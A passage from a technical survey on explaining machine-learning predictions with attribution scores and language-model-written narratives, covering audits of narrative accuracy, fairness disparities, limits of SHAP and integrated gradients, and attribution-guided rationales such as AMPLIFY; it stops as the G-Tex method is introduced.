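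Five of the dialogues were about SHAP scores. For factual correctness, the experts gave the generated answers an average of 2.35 and the templates 4.55. The laypeople's averages were 3.29 and 3.91, which was not a statistically significant difference. Even so, the laypeople preferred the generated answers. Some of the errors occurred because the researchers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart to make it easier to read, but the language model sometimes applied the usual convention that blue bars are negative.

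The experts were also unreliable judges. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all the dialogues, alpha for factual correctness was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though the calculation included only the three raters in each group who agreed most.

### Extracting rank, sign and value

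*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) replaced human judgement with an audit. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative without seeing the scores. For each feature in the text, it lists the implied rank, the direction of influence, the stated value and any general assumption. A program then compares the first three with the attribution table. Explingo's Grader instead uses a language model to judge whether a narrative is accurate.

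This audit produces four measures. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues introduced the first three for narratives, adapting them from research on disagreement between attribution methods. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* adds the fourth, completeness.

- Rank accuracy is the share of features whose order of importance in the text matches their order by absolute score.
- Sign accuracy is the share of features whose direction of influence in the text matches the sign of the score.
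- Value accuracy is the share of stated feature values that match the input.
- Completeness is the share of the features selected for the narrative that the text mentions.

The first three have the same formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M}\delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

Here $M$ is the set of features for which the extractor found the quantity in question, $x_j$ is the extracted quantity, and $x_j^*$ is the correct one. The function $\delta$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ.

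For example, a faulty narrative of the household energy forecast might be:

> The model forecasts that your household will use 196 kWh next week, above its average forecast of 180 kWh. The main reason is last week's high use of 215 kWh. The time of year also raises the forecast, and the one public holiday adds slightly more, because families spend holidays at home.

| Feature | Rank (text / table) | Sign (text / table) | Value (text / input) |
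|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's use | 1 / 1 | + / + | 215 / 215 |
| Week of the year | 2 / 2 | **+ / −** | not stated / 22 |
| Public holidays | 3 / 3 | + / + | 1 / 1 |

Sign accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%, because the narrative says the time of year raises the forecast when it actually lowers it. Rank accuracy and completeness are 100%. Value accuracy is also 100%, because the narrative states only two values and both are correct. A reader could not detect the error from the narrative alone. If it had given the size of each effect, a reader could have noticed that rises of 23, 15 and 8 kWh add up to 46 kWh, while the forecast is only 16 kWh above average.

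The percentages depend on how errors and omissions are counted. If the text had swapped the second and third features, that one mistake would have made two ranks wrong and reduced rank accuracy to 33%. If it had given last week's use as 251 kWh, value accuracy would have been 1 out of 2 under the formula above, or 2 out of 3 if unstated values were counted as correct, as He and Martens do.

A completeness measure can also weight features by the size of their scores. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical explanations, measures the share of the total absolute SHAP score that belongs to the features mentioned in the text. An energy narrative that left out the holiday would mention only two of the three features but cover 83% of the total (23 and 15 kWh out of 46 kWh). NEURON's narratives covered 94% on average over 30 runs.

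### How often narratives and extractors go wrong

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a football team would win a man-of-the-match award, whether a borrower was a good credit risk and whether a student would pass. They had four language models write narratives for 20 cases from each data set, with four features per narrative. Members of the research team wrote narratives for the same 60 cases. The team used GPT-4o as the extractor throughout.

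They first tested the extractor. They shuffled the SHAP scores among the features before generating 60 narratives, and the audit flagged all 60 when it compared them with the true tables. It also flagged 8 of the 60 human-written narratives. Seven of these contained real errors or wording too vague to determine a feature's rank or sign, so the audit raised one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. This is a good result, but it shows only that the audit can tell whether a narrative has at least one error, not that the extractor reads every feature correctly.

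With a detailed prompt, all four language models reached a sign accuracy of at least 96%. Rank accuracy was lower, at about 82% for Llama 3 70B and 88–91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A short prompt with the same data reduced rank accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. The human writers ranked features well (94–97%) but got about as many signs wrong as the language models and made more mistakes with values.

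Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also used embeddings to compare whole narratives with the human-written ones, but this was a poor way to find errors. The cosine similarity between generated narratives and their human counterparts was about 0.92 to 0.93. Reversing the order and every sign in the SHAP table lowered it by at most 0.011, because most of the words stay the same when "raises" becomes "lowers".

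The measured sign accuracy can depend on the extractor. *Who Are You Explaining To?* compares a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, with a rule-based extractor that looks for feature names and phrases such as "raises" or "positive contribution". For one set of narratives written for clinicians, sign accuracy was 91.7% with the rule-based extractor and 100% with GPT-5.4-mini. The rules are easy to reproduce but can miss a direction that the text only implies.

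### Assumptions that no score can confirm

The clause "because families spend holidays at home" is an assumption the narrator added. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked for such assumptions to explain why a feature might have contributed as it did. Their extractor rewrites each one as a general statement, but the attribution table contains nothing to check it against.

They tried to measure whether the assumptions were at least reasonable by using perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text unlikely. For a text of $N$ tokens with predicted probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_{N-1}$, it is

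$$PPL = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 extracted assumptions to make them unreasonable, perplexity fell in only five cases.

The method failed on assumptions written by language models. The researchers expected that reversing the signs in the SHAP tables would produce stranger assumptions and raise perplexity. Instead, perplexity fell for the narratives by Llama and Mistral and did not clearly change for those by GPT-4o and Claude. As with the holiday in the energy forecast, a language model can find a sensible reason for either sign. When He and Martens repeated the perplexity test, they got uninformative results and dropped it.

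Even a better measure of plausibility could not confirm that the predictor had learned the relationship.

### Scores that contradict common sense

The reversed tables also revealed a problem with signs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the four features and the sign of each score, then compared the narratives with the original tables. Given the usual error rates, they expected a narrator that followed its instructions to have a sign accuracy of about 4%.

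| Language model | Rank accuracy against the original table | Sign accuracy against the original table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–4% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5–6% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–3% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 2–4% | 15–18% |

The language models followed the false order but often changed the false signs back. In the student data, they most often did this for past class failures, which the reversed tables presented as helping a student to pass. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models' general knowledge overrode the prompt. Some of the changes may come from the extractor, which is also a language model and may misread an implausible sentence as a plausible one.

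True scores can be just as surprising. In the German credit data used in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, having no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history all counted in applicants' favour. These three values accounted for 43% of the sign errors there. GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, while the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, were right in 80–94% of cases.

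*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) documents a severe case with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. A 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the predictor gave a 94% probability of default. Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and purpose all increased the risk. But the scores for age, income and purpose were negative, meaning these features reduced the risk. Phi-2 also omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score, +0.33.

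The prompt had told Phi-2 to translate the evidence and not to draw its own inferences. The researchers had also set it to choose the most probable token at every step, which made the wrong narrative reproducible but no more accurate. They propose three checks for every narrative:

- Each feature it mentions must be among those supplied.
- Each direction must match the sign of the score.
- The feature with the largest score must appear.

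This narrative fails all three. Pratama and Tseng recommend using text from a fixed template in place of any narrative that fails. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from a single case how often such failures occur.

### Perfect fidelity to wrong scores

A narrative can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent the predictor. If a language model copied one of the reversed tables exactly, its narrative would score 100% on all four measures when checked against that table, yet give the wrong direction for every feature. If the language model changed one of the signs back, the narrative would score lower despite being closer to the predictor's real scores.

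The audit compares the written explanation with the table of attribution scores and never runs the predictor. A perfect result therefore shows that the explanation matches the scores, but not that it is faithful to the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as do He and Martens. An attribution method can produce misleading scores even in ordinary use, when nobody has deliberately reversed the table, and the audit will pass a narrative that repeats them.

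### Revising narratives until they pass

He and Martens use the audit to correct narratives as well as to grade them. Their system has up to four components, which they call agents:

- The Narrator writes and revises the text.
- The Faithful Evaluator extracts ranks, signs and values and compares them with the SHAP table. It reports which feature has which type of error, but not the correct answer.
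- The Faithful Critic adds the correct answer, for example by telling the Narrator to change an influence from positive to negative. One version is a set of rules, and the other uses a language model to summarise the feedback.
- The Coherence Agent suggests improvements to the flow and logic of the text. It does not see the SHAP table.

The Narrator revises the text in response, and the Evaluator checks it again. In designs without the Coherence Agent, the loop stops when the Evaluator finds no errors or after two revisions. With the Coherence Agent, every narrative goes through both revisions, even if it was already correct.

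He and Martens tested five combinations of these agents on 100 cases from five data sets: student results, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. Every test began with the same 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model. He and Martens had generated four sets and chosen the worst, to leave more room for improvement. The table gives the number of narratives with at least one reported error when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the roles.

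| Design | Agents besides the Narrator | At the start | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Evaluator | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Critic | Evaluator, language-model Critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Critic-Rule | Evaluator, rule-based Critic | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Coherent | Evaluator, language-model Critic, Coherence Agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Coherent-Rule | Evaluator, rule-based Critic, Coherence Agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |

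The Coherence Agent undid most of the gains. In one credit narrative, its feedback to the Narrator was to move a negative factor behind all the positive ones, which read better but broke the order of importance. Rank accuracy in the Coherent design fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, while sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 98.0%. Putting a feature in the wrong place usually matters less to a reader than giving it the wrong direction, but the agent's feedback sometimes also included reversing an influence to match common sense.

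The success of the Basic design is more surprising, because the Narrator's feedback indicates only that an error exists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could usually find the right answer in the SHAP table, which was still in the prompt. The Basic design worked less well with other models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 narratives flagged with the Basic design and five with the Critic design. Ten of the 14 remained flagged because the feedback was too vague. With Mistral Medium 3.1, the Basic design slightly reduced rank accuracy, from 89.8% to 88.7%.

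The Critic-Rule design gave more consistent results. The next table shows its accuracy at the start, after one revision and after two. Value accuracy began at about 99% for every model.

| Language model | Rank accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5 → 96.0 → 96.0 | 95.7 → 99.3 → 99.7 |
| GPT-5 | 88.5 → 95.7 → 96.8 | 96.3 → 99.7 → 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.2 → 97.0 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 98.0 → 98.0 |
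| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.7 → 95.5 → 98.0 | 95.2 → 98.5 → 99.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 → 91.2 → 93.0 | 94.0 → 97.0 → 99.0 |

The starting figures differ although the narratives are identical, because each language model also served as its own extractor. Vague wording was the main difficulty. If one effect is described as "slight" and another as "minor", the extractor has to guess which ranks higher. After ten rounds, 27 narratives across the five models were still flagged. The researchers inspected them and judged that 23 were flagged because of extraction mistakes.

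He and Martens tried to reduce such mistakes by having all five language models extract the information and vote. With the Basic design and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Narrator, voting left one flagged narrative. But it increased the number of flagged narratives for DeepSeek's Critic design from five to nine, because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others outvoted it. Longer narratives were also harder. With eight features instead of four, Claude's final rank accuracy under the Critic-Rule design was 93.9%.

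These results may be somewhat too favourable. In the main tests, the same language model revises the text, finds the errors and supplies the final accuracy figures, so the loop favours narratives that this model rates as correct. Some of the changes are real improvements, as when Claude replaced a vague description with "second most impactful". However, He and Martens inspected only the narratives that the Evaluator had flagged, so their counts would omit any errors it missed. They assumed, based on the earlier test of GPT-4o, that it rarely missed any.

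In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, a Qwen model writes the narratives and a Gemma model reviews them. In one case, a narrative for a patient listed all the main features under a heading about why the predictive model had predicted a stroke. The reviewing model sent the text back because two of those features, hypertension and gender, had negative scores.

### Differences between social groups

Average accuracy can hide errors that affect some people more than others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* covers 400 people who received an unfavourable decision, 100 from each of four data sets on credit, employment, school results and law school admission. The predictors did not use protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health. Five language models wrote narratives for each person under three conditions: with the protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them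 changed.

These conditions allow five comparisons, which help to locate the source of a difference.

| Narratives compared | What a difference points to |
|---|---|
| Two groups, with attributes shown | Any source |
| Two groups, with attributes withheld | The groups' other feature values |
| The same people, with attributes shown and withheld | Disclosure of the attributes |
| The same people, with the true and the swapped attribute | The value of that attribute |
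| Two groups, with the same attributes shown for both | The groups' other feature values |

The extractor was a Grok model from xAI, a company that had supplied none of the narrators. A manual check of 100 narratives found 94 of its extractions fully correct. The average results with protected attributes in the prompt were:

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Completeness |
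|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |

After correcting for the large number of tests, the researchers found 19 significant disparities in fidelity to the scores, 34 in the features that the narratives mentioned, and 6 in sentiment. Some of these results overlap. For example, a disclaimer that names both race and gender can count three times in one comparison, once for each attribute and once for the combined share.

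None of the 19 fidelity disparities involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Most came from errors that depended on a person's other feature values, not on the protected attribute itself. GPT-4o-mini usually reversed the effect of having one to five years of work experience, and 53% of the women in the employment data had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, it gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees, and labelling them as older barely changed the accuracy (34% and 32%).

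Differences in coverage more often came from the attribute itself. For 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants in the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share for that group fell to 10%. The disclaimers were accurate but took up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not.

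GPT-4o-mini mentioned health to 28% of students in poor health and 2% of those in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictor had not used health. Sign accuracy cannot detect this error, because health has no score in the table.

The researchers measured sentiment by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total of both. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls, and relabelling girls as boys reduced their average to 0.36. The label clearly had an effect, but it is uncertain how much the effect matters to a reader, because the word list comes from research on product reviews and the study did not ask how students perceived the narratives.

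Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and sentiment, but it could make fidelity worse. Without these attributes, GPT-4o-mini invented more feature values in the employment data, and its value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 with the attributes withheld showed no significant difference between groups on any measure, although 100 people per data set are too few to rule out smaller differences.

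## When the attribution scores themselves mislead

Some attribution scores mislead because of approximation errors, but most of the problems below arise even when the scores are exact. In those cases, the language model writes a sentence that makes a broader claim than the scores support.

### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can change a score and even its sign. Suppose the energy forecast from the earlier example rises by 0.66 kWh for each extra kWh the household used last week, whatever the other features are, and the household used 215 kWh. For a relationship this simple, SHAP and integrated gradients both give last week's usage a score of 0.66 × (215 − baseline).

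| Baseline for last week's use | Score | What a narrator might write |
|---|---|---|
| 180 kWh, the average of all households | +23 kWh | Last week's high use raises the forecast. |
| 250 kWh, the average of large households | −23 kWh | Last week's low use lowers the forecast. |
| 0 kWh | +142 kWh | Last week's use accounts for most of the forecast. |

All three scores are correct, but a homeowner who reads the second sentence without knowing the baseline will wrongly conclude that the household used little electricity by ordinary standards. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research by Sturmfels and colleagues showing that integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline can give opposite signs to most features of the same input. The paper counts this as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one set of scores as the only correct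 one. Many narratives don't state the baseline.

SHAP users face the same choice. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) distinguishes versions of SHAP that compare a case with a single reference case, the training data, or a set of counterfactual cases.

Integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, because its formula multiplies by the difference between the two. If neither the baseline week nor next week has a public holiday, holidays score zero. A narrator might then write that holidays played no part in the forecast, although the model might have forecast something quite different for a week with a holiday.

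### Correlated features

The common shortcut for computing SHAP values fills in missing features with values from other rows of the data, ignoring how they relate to the known features. When features are correlated, this creates impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The predictor was not trained on anything similar, so its output for these cases is close to arbitrary, but SHAP still includes it in the average. A language model explaining the scores might then write that the applicant's youth lowered the score, even though that effect occurs only among applicants who cannot exist. Readers are unlikely to notice, since fluent prose can make even anomalous inputs look sensible.

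The alternative is conditional SHAP, which averages only over realistic cases that share the known values, but it can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores postcode, in a town where postcode predicts income perfectly. One applicant's low income puts the output 10 points below average. Knowing either the income or the postcode is enough to expect this drop, so conditional SHAP gives each feature −5. The shortcut gives income −10 and postcode 0. A narrator working from the conditional scores would write that the applicant's postcode lowered the result by 5 points, even though the model would produce the same output for any postcode.

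Conditional Shapley scores and the shortcut that treats features as independent are certain to agree only when the features really are independent. Dependence between features also affects importance scores for a whole data set. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that one widely used Shapley measure gives a feature a score of zero only if that feature is independent of the target and of every other feature. The shortcut is usually the better choice for a narrative about what a model relied on, provided someone checks that the artificial cases it creates are not too unrealistic. Conditional scores are more useful for finding which features carry information about others.

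Correlation between features also makes feature rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. If a lender retrains it 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public data sets.

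They also proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each trained model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If one trained model relies more on income and another more on the ratio, any fixed ranking without ties must misrank the two features for one of the models. The result concerns a feature's average importance in a model, not its score for one applicant. A narrator may correctly write that this model relies mostly on income, but not that income matters more than debt for credit risk.

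### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They considered results to conflict when the top features, their order or their signs differed. They did not compare the scores directly, because LIME and SHAP scores are on different scales.

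Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

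On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This suggests that many conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. In the energy example, the gradient is +0.66 because slightly higher use last week would have raised the forecast. With the large-household baseline, integrated gradients gives −23 kWh. A narrator would write that last week's use "raises" or "lowers" the forecast depending on which score it receives, and the reader would not learn of the other result.

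In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a model that predicted defendants' risk scores. When they thought the two disagreed, they said which they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another 32% were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model.

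*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training predictors so that attribution methods agree more. This makes reports more consistent, but two methods can still give the same misleading answer. Gains from training on one method's scores also may not carry over to another's.

### Reading a score as a cause or as advice

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. A homeowner who sees a score of +23 kWh for last week's use might conclude that using less electricity this week will reduce what they need next week. But high use last week may reflect a cold spell that will continue regardless of how much electricity they use.

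Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients scores cannot in general support the sentence "If last week's use had been lower, the model would have forecast less", even though it concerns only the model.

Their theorem covers methods that combine completeness (the scores add up to the change from the baseline output) with a property called linearity. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The problem is easy to see with two models that have a single feature:

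| Feature value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Output of model B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the feature's score is 5 − 2 = +3 in both models. Raising the input to 3 lowers model A's output but raises model B's. A narrator who reads +3 as "a higher value would raise the prediction" is therefore correct only for model B.

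Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is always possible under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. Then, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. A rule that uses only the scores therefore cannot guarantee better results than random guessing about whether the output will rise, fall or stay the same. Formally, if sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of correctly recognising each of two behaviours, then

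$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin flip already achieves equality.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that scores mislead for most models in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight data sets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted the direction of the effect, or whether the effect would be large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

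The paper also gives an example of the misreading from a study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. That may be true, but a Shapley value can also be near zero because positive and negative effects cancel out.

Some later papers overstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues describe it as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores about changes to the input. It leaves several options open:

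- For a linear model, the scores do reveal the effect of a change.
- For very small changes, the gradient is reliable.
- For larger changes, users can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which small changes to a group of ten features matter, without false alarms, if the model's output does not change too abruptly.

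A narrative can also still report the scores as comparisons with the baseline.

### Can irrelevant features outrank relevant ones?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object that even exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, here called A and B. If A is "yes", the output is always 1. If A is "no", the output is 1.5 when B is "yes" and −0.5 when B is "no". For a case in which both are "yes", and with all four combinations equally likely, the average outputs are:

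| Known features | None | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Adding A first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it after B lowers it by 0.25, so A scores 0. Adding B first raises it by 0.5, and adding it after A changes nothing, so B scores 0.25. A alone guarantees the output of 1, so changing B would have no effect. But a narrator working from these scores would write that B raised the prediction above average and A made no difference.

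In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) measured how common this is by examining all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 0.2%. These figures treat every function and input as equally likely, which is not true of trained models or real data. Létoffé and colleagues have since constructed continuous models with the same problem, so it is not limited to yes-or-no features.

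Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what they are supposed to measure. In the example, B influences the model when A is "no" or unknown, and the Shapley formula includes the case where A is unknown. The scores therefore correctly divide the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. But the objection succeeds against a sentence such as "the model predicted this because of B", which suggests that B mattered in this particular case.

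The critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the function that assigns a value to each subset of features. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), they blame this function, not Shapley values themselves, for the problem. Their replacement gives a subset the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, A then scores 1 and B scores 0.

The corrected scores have two drawbacks. They are never negative, so a narrator could report that a prediction depends on income but not whether income raised or lowered it. They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, which rules out a fast general method for any score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features. The critics' software, nuSHAP, can avoid this difficulty by checking a sample of inputs,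 but its guarantee then covers only that sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set of iris flowers. These results are more mixed than the "essentially no correlation" they reported.

### Other remedies

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact scores quickly, without going through every subset of features. This eliminates sampling error, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that these scores are exact only for a specific way of assigning values to subsets. Exact computation does not help with choosing a baseline, with correlated features, or with the critics' example, in which the scores were already exact.

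Causal versions of SHAP estimate what would happen if someone set a feature to a given value and other features changed as a result. Raising an applicant's income, for example, also lowers the debt-to-income ratio. These versions come closer to what readers want to know, but they need a causal model of how the features affect one another, and a wrong model would produce wrong scores.

Caraker and colleagues recommend handling unstable rankings by averaging the attribution scores from at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the difference between features is unclear. The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn. But an applicant turned down by one model needs to know what that model relied on, which the average may not show.

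Removal tests check the scores against the model's behaviour by erasing the highest-scoring features. The output may fall sharply only because the altered input is unlike the training data, so a method called ROAR retrains the model without those features and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random features. Retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model, which may rely on a correlated feature instead.

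*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a more controlled test for text classifiers. Researchers plant a word in the training data that gives away the label, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. Few other tests have a known right answer, but a method that finds a planted word may still miss subtler patterns.

None of these remedies allows users to take scores on trust, because developers can also build models that yield innocuous attributions.

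### What a narrative can do

A hybrid system can avoid claiming more than the attribution scores support, though better prose cannot correct misleading scores. The prompt can require the narrator to name the baseline and to describe effects on the prediction, not causes in the world. The system can also run several attribution methods with the same baseline and report any differences in the sign or ranking of the scores. Before suggesting a change to the input, it should run the predictor on the changed input.

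Suppose that LIME agreed with SHAP about last week's use and the time of year but gave the holiday a negative score. The energy narrative could then read:

> The model forecasts 196 kWh for your household next week, compared with its average forecast of 180 kWh for all households. According to SHAP, last week's use adds 23 kWh to that average, the time of year subtracts 15 kWh and the public holiday adds 8 kWh. According to a second method, LIME, the holiday lowers the forecast. If last week's use had been 180 kWh and everything else the same, the model would have forecast 173 kWh. These figures describe the model's forecast, not the causes of your electricity use.

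This version is much longer than the original narrative and gives the homeowner more to work through, although narratives were chosen partly for their brevity. A system could show the short version by default and add the holiday warning only when the methods disagree. Both versions should keep the baseline.

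## Guiding a language model's explanation of its own answer with attributions

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no separate predictor to compute attributions for, so the attribution scores must come from the language model itself or from a smaller stand-in. Researchers have used these scores in three main ways: they put the important words into example answers, build them into the network, or send them back to the model as feedback on a first draft.

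### Attributed words in worked examples

The earliest of these systems aimed at better answers, not better explanations. A language model often does better on a task if its prompt contains a few solved examples, especially if each one includes a rationale, a short text that leads to the answer. People usually have to write the rationales. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, generated them from attribution scores instead. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

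1. Choose a small, open stand-in model, such as GPT-2 or BERT, whose gradients are cheap to compute.
2. Find examples that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which the stand-in is most confidently wrong.
3. Compute the stand-in's attribution scores for the correct answer and take the five highest-scoring words.
4. Put these words in a fixed sentence between the question and the answer of each example.

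For a film review, the sentence might list "great" and "amazing" as important clues that the answer is "positive". The large model reads several such examples before it answers a new question.

The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks, which include recognising sarcasm and judging what caused an event.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.8% | 60.8% |
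| Human-written rationales | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| Attributed words, examples chosen at random | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| Attributed words, examples chosen as in step 2 | 67.2% | 72.7% |

AMPLIFY raised accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when Krishna and colleagues chose the examples at random. Isolating the effect of the attributed words would require testing the originally selected examples without those words.

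The rationales also don't explain the large model's answers, because the attribution scores describe GPT-2 and concern the correct answer, which the large model had not given. Choosing examples for the faithfulness of their attributions did not work best either. With GPT-3.5, it led to 69.7% accuracy, three points lower than choosing the examples on which GPT-2 was most confidently wrong.

In *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) computed attributions directly on the language model instead of using a stand-in. This was feasible because their models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They computed the scores with Kernel SHAP or with DeepLift, which traces contributions back through the network relative to a baseline. They also tried two kinds of rationale without attributions. One was a list of words the model named as important, and the other was a free-text explanation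 the model wrote after seeing the correct answer.

The 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B averaged 54% accuracy without rationales, 58% with AMPLIFY, 61% with DeepLift words and 65% with free-text explanations. These are simple averages over five data sets and two ways of choosing examples. The free-text explanations, which helped most, were not based on attributions.

A second experiment with Mistral-7B compared sources of important words over ten runs. Average accuracy was 57.5% with Kernel SHAP, 57.7% with DeepLift, 57.6% with words that the model named itself and 54.6% with random words. Relevant words raised accuracy by about three percentage points over random words, whether an attribution method or the model itself had chosen them.

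Bhan and colleagues say they did not assess the quality of the rationales. They recommend free text for users who want only accurate answers, and attributed words for users who also want to test faithfulness, because a list of words is easier to test than a paragraph.

### How G-Tex builds important tokens into the network

In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) aimed for faithfulness. Their system, G-Tex, uses encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the whole input before a decoder writes the output. In e-SNLI, one of their data sets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is asleep at home" contradicts a sentence about a woman giving a sign to a camera, and the human-written explanation is that she cannot do both at once.

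G-Tex also has four steps:

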